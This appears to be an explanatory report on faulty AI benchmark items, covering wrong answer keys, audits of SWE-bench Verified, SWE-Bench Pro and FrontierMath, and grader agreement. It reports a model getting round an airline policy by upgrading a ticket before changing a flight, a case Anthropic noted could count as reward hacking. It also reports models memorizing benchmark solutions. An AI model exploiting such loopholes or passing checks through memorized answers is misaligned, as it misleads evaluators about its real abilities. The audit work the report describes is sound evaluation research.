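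One flagged item concerns a man who hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the next costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The answer key gives $75, counting the last two hours at $30 each. Of 134 models, 107, including every leading reasoning model, answered $105, doubling the price again for the last hour. Land and Bikel classed the item as ambiguous, so the models' agreement pointed to a real fault but did not establish that $105 was the only right answer.

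Measuring the detector's accuracy required a verdict on every item, and human review of about 20,000 was impractical, so GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and judged whether each key was wrong. Excluding items it considered subjective, it judged the key wrong in 95% of the top 200. It judged 81% of all 874 flagged items to be either wrong or subjective, against 3% of the unflagged items. But more than 18,000 items were unflagged, so that 3% is about 550 items, compared with about 710 flagged ones. By GPT-5.4's verdicts, the detector therefore found only a little over half of the suspect items.

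Those verdicts are not fully independent evidence, because GPT-5.4 is a strong model and the detector looks for items where strong models disagree with the answer key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that does not rule out a bias shared by many models. Land and Bikel also reviewed the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified many faults but sometimes accepted the key when the item was ambiguous.

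A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models answered differently from the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. The statistical method needs a large and varied group of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven, where simple counting did slightly better. An evaluator with only a few models to run on a new benchmark therefore gains little from using the statistical method.

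The detector cannot use an item that every model fails, because the item doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel separately inspected the 27 items that every generative model had missed. Their notes class 22 as having wrong keys and five as subjective, so none was simply too hard. But nearly all came from benchmarks that ask which of two or more responses is better, and mechanical rules often set the keys. In several, the key rated a one-sentence summary above a full answer, such as a recipe with no ingredients above a complete one. If every model failed a question on a graduate physics test, the question could well be hard rather than faulty.

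GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shows how a sound item can resemble a faulty one. Land and Bikel treated its keys as correct because two experts had validated each question, but the detector still flagged 6 of 165. On these questions, the weaker models guessed almost at random, while the stronger ones chose the same plausible option. However, *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three disputed GPQA items by hand and found independent support for the view that one had a wrong key. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed one of its wrong options twice.

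The assumption that a single ability drives every score can also mislead an auditor. *BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, allows for several abilities and draws on 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. The benchmarks it covers include WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Ai2 gave models credit for refusing or failing to provide this knowledge, and models with stronger general reasoning scored lower. An auditor who used general reasoning as the measure of ability could mistake sound WMDP items for mislabeled ones.

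### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Programming tasks have no answer options for models to agree on, so auditors have to examine the code and the tests. OpenAI ran its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 of 500 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each selected task. If any of them raised a problem, another team checked it.

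The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details, such as the function name in the pylint task. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. These faults had also survived a review in 2024, when OpenAI built the benchmark and had three experts examine each of 1,699 tasks to screen out such problems. The later reviewers may have done better because there were more of them, or because they could use hundreds of failed attempts to locate the faults.

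GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To find out whether models had memorized the benchmark, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Another model rated how much task-specific detail each answer revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

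### Agents that inspect tasks and run tests

By July, OpenAI had also audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrawn the recommendation. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two separate ways.

In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, worked inside each task's software environment, where they could read nearby code, run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. This helped them distinguish missing requirements from ordinary vagueness. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

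In the other review, five engineers examined each task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the original fix before seeing any of the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases the agents had categorized. They differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The agents could run the tests, but a test suite that passes incomplete work produces no error to investigate, so a reviewer has to think of the missing test. That may explain some of the gap, though the engineers were also more willing in general to call a task broken.

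Both counts depend on the filter. The engineers reviewed only tasks it had flagged, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of them. An engineer who knows a task was flagged may expect to find a fault. Including some of the 445 unflagged tasks would have shown how often reviewers call an ordinary task broken and how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### More passes than sound tasks

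OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is about 587 tasks, more than either count of sound tasks.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |

The minimum assumes that the model passed every remaining task. If it passed 90% of them, it must also have passed more than half of the broken tasks (109 by the agents' count or 153 by the engineers'). Undetected faults among the remaining tasks would also raise the minimum.

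Weak tests can explain some of these passes. If they were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, at least 26 of the 56 passes came from tasks with a different main fault. By the engineers' figures, about 69 tasks had weak tests, so at least 36 of the 105 passes came from other tasks. The main faults in the remaining tasks were over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, all of which should make passing harder.

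Memorized solutions are one possible explanation. A model that has seen the original fix can supply a function name or feature that the task never mentions, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. In February, OpenAI found less memorization on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But a model needs only the missing detail to pass. The model could also have guessed that detail from the project's naming habits, because an over-strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all. Separating these causes would require checking the results for each task and the code that passed.

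The calculation also means that an evaluator cannot treat broken tasks as automatic failures and infer that the highest possible score is about 70%.

### Auditing only the failures

OpenAI chose tasks for the SWE-bench Verified audit because o3 had trouble with them. Many auditors also start with failures, because a surprising failure is a reason to suspect the item and a strong model has few failures to check. But starting with failures biases the corrected score upward.

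Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 test items, but eight of its 20 failures are false fails and two of its 80 passes are false passes. The correct score is 80 + 8 − 2, or 86. An evaluator who audits only the failures finds the eight false fails and reports 88. Such an audit can never lower a score, and even if it finds every false fail, the corrected score is too high by the number of false passes.

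OpenAI's categories for SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. They have no separate category for tests that check too little. METR found false passes because its maintainers looked at fixes that had passed the tests.

On four of their six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reduced the reviewers' work by auditing only the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. This leaves in place wrong answers that were marked correct, and it can also favor the model whose failures are audited. Suppose two models each score 80 out of 100, and each fails ten faulty items that the other passes. If the evaluator audits only the first model's failures and voids the ten faulty items among them, the first model scores 80 out of 90, or 89%. The second loses ten passes and scores 70 out of 90, or 78%.

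Something like this may have happened with UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate physics questions. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol, 86.5% to 83.0%. The physicists then removed 18 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in the audit runs, and GPT-5.6-Sol took the lead, 92.1% to 90.9%. They also changed the grading procedure and ran the models again, so the choice of questions may not be the reason the ranking changed.

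Checking a random sample of passes would reduce the bias, but the sample has to be fairly large. With two false passes among 80, a sample of 20 has a 56% chance of missing both. If the evaluator finds one, scaling up gives an estimate of four, twice the real number. Checking every pass is the surest way to correct the score from 88 to 86, but it takes four times as much work as checking the 20 failures.

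### When models share the key's mistake

All the methods that depend on model answers can miss a wrong key if the models give the same wrong answer. The estimated ceiling is then high, and the evaluator has no failure to audit. This can happen because the models memorized the key, or because their answers reflect the same misconception that its writer had.

Tests for memorization can help auditors decide where to look for faulty items. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options from medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization does not seem to explain most of their success. It could still explain why a model gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. A model may also sometimes infer a question from distinctive options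 without having memorized it.

Comparing two audits gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. On the MMLU questions, all 12 models disagreed with the answer key for 34 of the 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had corrected, or 40%. If this method caught 40% of all the wrong keys, and it found 63, then there are about 158 in total. The two methods together found 114, which leaves about 44 undetected. This estimate assumes that the experts reviewed the same 5,406 questions as the models, and that errors one method finds easily are no easier than average for the other. Obvious errors are probably easy for both, in which case the number undetected is higher.

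To find those errors, people have to answer randomly selected questions without seeing the key or the models' responses. If 158 of the 5,406 keys were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about nine wrong keys. That would be enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but most of the wrong keys would remain in the benchmark. Experts who share a question writer's misconception would also miss the resulting error.

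## What happens to scores and rankings when faulty items are removed or corrected?

Removing or correcting faulty items usually raises scores, because most known faults cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The effect on rankings depends on whether the faults hurt some models more than others. In June 2026, corrections to a mathematics benchmark added more than 30 points to one leading model's score but left the order of the models much the same. In other cases, a small fix to a grader has reversed the order.

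### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a large integer or a matrix. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level.

Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI launched the benchmark. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. On May 11, 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid.

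Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on June 12, after people had reviewed the problems. According to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), leaving 338 in the benchmark.

The first estimate may have been so low because a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A second reviewer can read a solution in much less time, but may accept the same wrong step as the first. Models could not help check the answers in 2024, when the best solved less than 2% of the problems. A model's disagreement with the key became useful evidence only once models could solve most of the benchmark.

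### The same models on both versions

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* lists version 1 scores, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists version 2 scores. Two models appear in both. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and the number of problems that Epoch keeps private for testing.

| Problems | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | GPT-5.5 | 51.7% (150 of 290) | 85.3% (243 of 285) |
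| Tiers 1–3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% (107 of 290) | 59.6% (170 of 285) |
| Tier 4 | GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |

In Tiers 1–3, the corrections alone could explain the rise. Suppose all 128 changed problems were private, leaving 162 unchanged, and the corrected problems are about as hard as the unchanged ones. GPT-5.5 would then pass about 138 of the 162 unchanged problems in both versions, so only about 12 of its original 150 passes would have come from the 128 faulty problems. By the same calculation, Gemini would have passed about 97 unchanged problems and 10 faulty ones.

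If so, both models failed nearly all the faulty problems. This would also explain why GPT-5.5's lead grew from 15 to 26 points. A problem that both models fail counts in the total but adds nothing to the gap between them, so it makes the models look closer than they are without changing which one is ahead.

The Tier 4 result is harder to explain. Epoch changed 19 of the 50 problems there. Removing seven of them could have raised GPT-5.5's score to 41% at most (17 of 41). To get from 17 passes to 29 through the corrections alone, the model would have had to fail all 12 corrected problems in their old form, pass all 12 in their new form, and keep every one of its earlier passes. That is possible but unlikely, because the same model would be failing about 40% of the problems that had not changed. Some of the rise probably came from chance or from different test settings. (Version 2 has 41 private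 Tier 4 problems, but 72.5% matches 29 of 40, so one problem may have gone unscored.)

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the ranking was similar on version 2, with higher scores "across the board". This evidence is weaker for Tier 4 than for the other tiers, because with 41 problems the standard error of a 70% score is about seven points. Two models a few points apart could easily swap places on another run.

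Later results suggest that few wrong keys remain in Tier 4. By the end of September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a listing of Epoch's data. The problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, so a model is very unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. But Epoch used AI to help find the errors. If a model used in that review shared a misconception with the models tested later, their agreement with the new key would be weaker evidence that the key is correct.

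### Old answers or new runs

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so Epoch regraded the saved answers. Five entries gained a pass: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort.

The other fault was in the problem's wording. Epoch corrected it and reran the problem only on models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, two of which passed. The weaker models kept their failing marks, although Epoch never tested them on the corrected version. This saved money with little loss of accuracy, since one problem was worth about two points and a model scoring under 10% would probably have failed it anyway.

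Xiao and Cai (2026) distinguished similarly between rescoring and rerunning in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules, such as tax law, to a case. If the rules, the question and the facts of the case stay the same, an evaluator can correct the key or the grader and rescore the existing answers. If the correction adds a missing rule or changes what the question asks for, the evaluator has to rerun the models, because the old answers respond to a different question.

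They then rescored the unchanged answers of three models on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench SARA (passes out of 96) | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| RuleArena Tax (passes out of 300) | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| ConditionalQA (average score) | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The answers in the first benchmark are amounts of tax. Its grader deleted decimal points before reading the number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It rejected that answer, although the key was $259,487 and it was supposed to accept anything within about 10%. It also rejected every answer to the four questions whose key was zero. Fixing both faults raised each model's score by more than 80 percentage points and moved GPT-6 Luna from first place to last. The new order is not firm either, since the top model passed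 only four more questions than the bottom one and each model answered each question once.

Some answer keys in RuleArena Tax were wrong. The tax form requires the filer to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative, but the program that produced the keys didn't change negative results to zero. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 keys. The models stayed in the same order, although Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 passes to four. Haiku lost one pass on a return where several of its mistakes had cancelled out, so that its answer matched the wrong key.

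Correcting the grading on ConditionalQA lowered scores. When a model's answer was missing from the results file, usually because it was in an invalid format, the grader dropped the question from that model's average. Gemma had 53 missing answers out of 285, and Haiku had none. When Xiao and Cai counted missing answers as failures, Gemma went from almost level with Haiku to 11 points behind, and fell below GPT-6 Luna. Whether a formatting failure should count as a failure of reasoning is debatable, but the original averages covered different sets of questions for different models.

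Correcting graders that check too little would also lower scores. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, the agent must tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right cost but the wrong verdict on the budget, and the grader gave these replies full marks. Because the replies did not come from agents, the test does not show how often agents have passed because of this fault.

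### Removing tasks from a benchmark

Removing faulty items takes less work than correcting them, but it can eliminate a large part of a benchmark. τ-bench tests AI agents in customer-service roles, where they must follow a company's policy while dealing with a simulated customer. A Princeton University leaderboard for the airline part of the benchmark leaves out 24 of the 50 tasks. Later releases of τ-bench have fixed faulty tasks instead.

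With only 26 tasks left, each counts for almost four points, and the standard error of a 60% score rises from about seven points to nearly ten. The shorter test may also be easier if the faulty tasks were mostly complicated ones, such as changes to a booking with several passengers. Fixing the tasks instead of removing them would avoid both problems but would require new runs.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured how voiding faulty tasks affects several public leaderboards. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, search the files of 168 benchmarks for faults in the instructions, environment and grading. The agent rated a fault as major if the fault made the task unsolvable, and minor if a test-taker with enough expertise could overcome it. It found major faults in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks and only minor faults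 in another 15.1%.

For some benchmarks, the auditor also read records of how agents had attempted each task. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and changed some models' rankings. Across five leaderboards, removing every task with a major or minor fault raised scores by 10.5% on average, and removing only those with major faults still raised them by several points.

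Removing any group of tasks that models find harder than average raises scores, so higher scores do not by themselves show that the removed tasks were faulty. Suppose models pass 70% of a benchmark on average, and removing a quarter of the tasks raises this to 80%. The models must have passed 40% of the removed tasks, which could mean that those tasks were broken or just difficult.

This is a real concern for strict removal because a minor fault is, by definition, one that an expert can work around. A task with such a gap in its instructions may be testing expertise, which is often what the benchmark is for. In audits that used only the task files, human reviewers also fully confirmed a smaller share of the sampled minor faults (63% of 30) than of the major ones (73% of 56). On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could see the attempts, reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 major faults. So the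 conservative figure is the better estimate of how much faults lower scores, though it could be too high if seeing a failed attempt makes the auditor more likely to blame the task. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes to 22 tasks without having seen the audit. Most of the fixes were for faults in the tasks themselves, and the auditor had independently found 14 of these 21 faults. OpenAI instead stopped using SWE-bench Verified after its own audit.

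### When a repair changes the test

To repair an item, someone has to decide what it was meant to test. This can be hard, as with the airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer wants to change a flight booked on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy does not allow this, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse. But the policy did allow a cabin upgrade, so the model upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight.

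The benchmark scored this as a failure. When Anthropic announced the model in November 2025, it described the episode as creative problem-solving and called the solution legitimate. It also acknowledged that finding a way around intended limits could in other settings count as reward hacking, satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

An evaluator could relabel the task to accept the upgrade, because the written policy permits it, or close the loophole in the policy so that refusal remains the only right answer. The first choice tests whether an agent can find everything the rules allow, and the second tests whether it will refuse a customer when the rules require it. Both are reasonable things to test, but scores that include different versions of the task don't measure quite the same thing. Some of RuleArena's airline questions raise a similar problem because they did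 not say how to allocate baggage allowances. Other researchers resolved this by asking for the cheapest allocation, and Xiao and Cai count the revised version as a new task.

Repairs can also add faults. The BenchMarker paper, which presents a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, reports new flaws in 56% to 68% of the items that models had rewritten. As with medical exams, a flaw in how a question is written does not always make it ill-posed. But at those rates, evaluators cannot assume that a model's rewrite of a benchmark is cleaner than the original, so they need to check the new items as carefully as the old ones.

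Some faulty items cannot be reliably corrected. In PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent's actions broke a policy, the test set contains 60 groups of records in which the inputs are identical but the answer keys conflict. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 of these records. In each group, a key may be wrong, or the summary of the agent's actions may have left out the detail that distinguished the cases. Nobody can relabel the records because they do not show which of these happened.

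*HLE-Verified* (Zhai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, into verified, revised and uncertain ones. This lets an evaluator report how much of a score depends on the uncertain questions. Suppose a benchmark has 75 settled questions (verified or revised) and 25 uncertain ones, and a model passes 60 of the settled ones. Its score on those is 80%, but its true score on all 100 could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. If another model passes 57 of the settled questions, the first model leads on those, but the uncertain questions could reverse the order.

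### The case for leaving errors in

Leaving a benchmark unchanged keeps new scores comparable with old ones. On Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath, scores rose from under 2% in November 2024 to about 52% in April 2026. Comparing the 2024 score with a score of 85% on version 2 would exaggerate the improvement, because part of the rise would come from the corrections.

LLM Reference's ranking of 26 models on Tier 4 mixes scores from versions 1 and 2. Nearly all the scores come from version 2, but GPT-5.5 Pro is ranked eleventh on its version 1 score of 39.6%. That rank is probably much too low, because GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on version 1, and GPT-5.5 later scored 72.5% on version 2.

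An evaluator can avoid this by labeling the versions clearly and running some older models on the new one. Epoch kept its old results on a separate page, and on the day it released version 2 it started a run of GPT-5 Pro, a model from October 2025. Models with scores on both versions can then be used to convert scores from one to the other, much as exam boards equate two versions of a paper. The conversion looks fairly reliable in Tiers 1–3, where GPT-5.5's score rose by a factor of 1.65 and Gemini's by 1.62. In Tier 4, GPT-5.5's score doubled, so the same conversion would not work there. Two models are also a weak basis for converting the scores of others, and the method fails for older models that nobody can run any more.

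Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, give a statistical argument for tolerating errors. They consider an evaluator who wants to know which of two models is better and can collect a fixed number of labels, some of which will be wrong. They prove that it is better to collect one label each for more items than to follow the usual advice of collecting several labels for each item and taking the majority.

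The reason is easiest to see with questions that have two possible answers. Suppose each key is wrong with probability *e*, whichever model is being tested. A wrong key turns passes into fails and fails into passes, so on average

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap.

Wrong answer keys shrink the gap between two models' scores, but the better model still scores higher on average as long as fewer than half the keys are wrong. Chance can reverse the order, though this is less likely with more items.

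When the number of labels is fixed, labeling more items once can rank two models more reliably than labeling fewer items several times. Suppose one model is truly four points better, the two models disagree on 20% of items, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. If an evaluator labels 300 items once, the expected gap shrinks to 2.4 points, and the better model has about an 82% chance of scoring higher. If the evaluator instead labels 100 items three times each and takes the majority, the error rate falls to about 10% and the expected gap is 3.2 points, but the better model's chance of scoring higher is only about 76% because there are a third as many items.

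This argument is about how to spend a labeling budget. It doesn't justify keeping a key that is known to be wrong, since the error has already been found and correcting it makes the comparison more accurate. But the argument is relevant to items that are only suspect. In a test with 400 sound two-answer items and 100 suspect ones, keeping all 500 ranks two models slightly more reliably than removing the 100 if 20 of the suspect keys are wrong, but slightly less reliably if 30 are wrong. The two options are equally reliable when a little over a quarter of the suspect keys are wrong.

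The case for keeping suspect items is stronger when answers are open-ended, because both models usually fail an item whose key is wrong. An item that both models fail adds no noise to the comparison, and the suspect items that turn out to be sound add useful information. This fits the FrontierMath results, where errors in more than 40% of the problems had little effect on the ranking.

### When tolerating errors goes wrong

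The argument assumes that errors don't depend on which model is answering. Suppose model A would score 80% with correct grading and model B 77%, but the grader rejects A's way of writing fractions on one item in twenty. A loses about four points and falls behind B. Adding more items of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

OpenExempt, a benchmark about which property a bankrupt person can keep, gives models some intermediate amounts as steps already solved. Xiao and Cai found that some of those amounts are too low. They wrote a simplified version of the task and gave 69 cases to Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma. With the amounts corrected, Haiku's number of correct answers rose from 50 to 68 and GPT-6 Luna's from 66 to 68, while Gemma's fell from 65 to 64. With no amounts given, every model answered all 69 correctly.

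Haiku lost 19 passes because of the faulty amounts and the others lost three or four each, which made three equally capable models look unequal. Haiku may have relied on the material it was given more than the others did, which many users would want in an assistant. Rescoring could not have fixed this, because the faulty amounts had changed the models' answers.

Errors also matter more as scores approach the maximum. If correct solutions never matched the answer keys for the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on version 1. Four models listed by LLM Reference have since scored between 90% and 100% on version 2, but all would have scored within a few points of 62% on version 1. A model could have scored higher than 62% only by giving the same wrong answers as the keys, so one that had memorized the keys could have ranked above one that solved every problem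 correctly.

Corrected scores can matter even when the ranking stays the same. Someone choosing between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for mathematical work would have made the same choice with either version of FrontierMath. But GPT-5.5 failed almost half the problems in Tiers 1–3 of version 1 and only about one in seven in version 2, which could affect whether someone relies on it for such work at all. The difference also matters to a developer or government that treats reaching a fixed score as a sign of danger.

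## What should be done when qualified graders disagree?

Correcting an item requires someone to decide the right answer, and experts often disagree. If two disagree, an evaluator can ask a third to decide, but whether that is the right remedy depends on why the first two disagreed.

### Three causes of disagreement

If one of the graders has made a mistake, such as misreading the response or making an algebra error, pointing it out should end the disagreement. For example, a grader who rejected P/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6P/18 will normally accept it after seeing that the two are equal.

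Graders may disagree because the item or the rubric is unclear, so they are in effect answering different questions. Two physicists who use different conventions on CritPt's challenge 44 will get different energies without either making a mistake. A rubric can cause the same problem if it awards a mark for a "well-supported" claim without specifying how much support is enough. The remedy is to state the convention in the item or define the term in the rubric.

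Graders can also understand the item and the rubric in the same way and still judge differently. Two editors may agree on what "fluent" means, yet one may call an awkward sentence fluent while the other does not. More information won't resolve this kind of disagreement, so the evaluator has to choose whose judgment counts or record both judgments.

An evaluator can often find the cause of a disagreement by asking the graders to exchange reasons and grade again. If a grader changes a verdict after learning of an overlooked fact, the original verdict was probably a mistake. If the graders disagree about what a word in the rubric means, the rubric needs revision. But people also defer to confident or senior colleagues, so agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, and the evaluator should keep the original verdicts.

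### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by chance. Two graders who each pass 95% of responses at random will agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would be expected if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but assigned the verdicts at random:

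κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. In both cases below, graders A and B judge 100 responses and agree on 90.

| | Half the responses pass | Nearly all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 88 |
| Both fail | 45 | 2 |
| Only A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 5 |
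| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the second case, each grader passes 93 responses and fails seven. Chance alone would produce 87% agreement (0.93² + 0.07²), and the graders agree on 90%, only three of the 13 percentage points possible above chance. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which responses fail, since both graders failed only two of the 12 responses that at least one of them failed. This is a serious weakness if failures are rare and important, such as harmful replies from a usually harmless chatbot. It matters much less if the evaluator only wants the overall pass rate, which both graders put at 93%.

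Some researchers therefore report several measures together. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two authors independently sorted language models' behavior into eight categories. They agreed in 86.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.806 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.847. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and falls less when one label dominates. In the second case above, it would be 0.89.

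Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two graders by counting agreeing pairs. Five graders form ten pairs. If three pass a response and two fail it, three of the pairs agree on a pass and one agrees on a fail, so agreement on that response is 40%. With a four-to-one split, it is 60%.

None of these measures identifies the cause of a disagreement. Kappa is perfect when all the graders share the same misconception and poor when a careful grader is paired with a careless one.

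### Two model graders, one of them usually wrong

Omni-MATH is a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe a cleaned version called Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice and set aside 247 that nobody could fairly score against an exact answer, for example because they required a proof or referred to a missing picture.

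Two model graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, then marked five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems. The benchmark's creators had trained Omni-Judge for this purpose. The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, so their raw agreement was about 92%.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. The benchmark was at fault in 14, of which 11 had wrong or incomplete keys and three were ill-posed problems that remained after the cleaning. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case the key was a sum and GPT-5 had simplified it to n(n+1)/3, rounded up. Omni-Judge rejected the answer because the key contained no rounding, although the two expressions are equal for every n. On the hard cases, the mathematicians consulted a panel of AI models that included GPT-5, whose own answers were in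 dispute. This is a weakness, although readers can check an algebraic identity like the one above for themselves.

Disagreement between graders therefore does not show that an item is ambiguous. If the sample is typical, an evaluator who discarded all 338 problems would have lost about 290 sound ones. Replacing the weaker grader was the better remedy, and it affected the results. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini did the grading but not when Omni-Judge did. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the choice of grader changed one model's score by 12 points.

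However, the better grader was sometimes wrong. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and GPT-5 had given a general formula that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini marked the formula wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key. Omni-Judge accepted the formula, though for bad reasons.

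Agreement between graders can also hide faulty items. The problems set aside included 61 whose original version had a picture. On 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer, and a manual check confirmed that the information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. An evaluator who looked for faulty items only where the graders disagreed would have found one of the 28.

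### Four ways to treat a three-to-two split

Suppose five qualified people grade a model's response to an item, and three pass it and two fail it. The evaluator has four main options.

| Remedy | Result of the split | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass, the same as if all five had agreed | The two dissenters are mistaken |
| Unanimity filter | No score, because the evaluator voids the item | The items that remain still represent the subject |
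| Expert adjudication | Pass, fail, or send the item for repair | The adjudicator knows more than the graders did |
| Full distribution | 60% pass | The dissent reflects judgment more than error |

Majority voting works well against random mistakes. Suppose each of five graders is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they grade 1,000 responses to perfectly sound items. The majority will be right on about 942. The votes would fall as follows:

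| Vote | Responses | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 328 | Over 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 416 | 98% |
| 3 to 2 | 256 | 80% |

About a quarter of the responses split the graders three to two, even though no item is faulty. A majority that narrow is no more reliable than a single grader, because the two minority votes cancel two of the majority votes and leave one.

The unanimity filter would keep only 328 of these responses. The verdicts on them would be almost perfectly accurate, but the evaluator would lose two thirds of a sound test. In practice, the remaining test would probably also be easier, because graders disagree more often on difficult or unusual responses.

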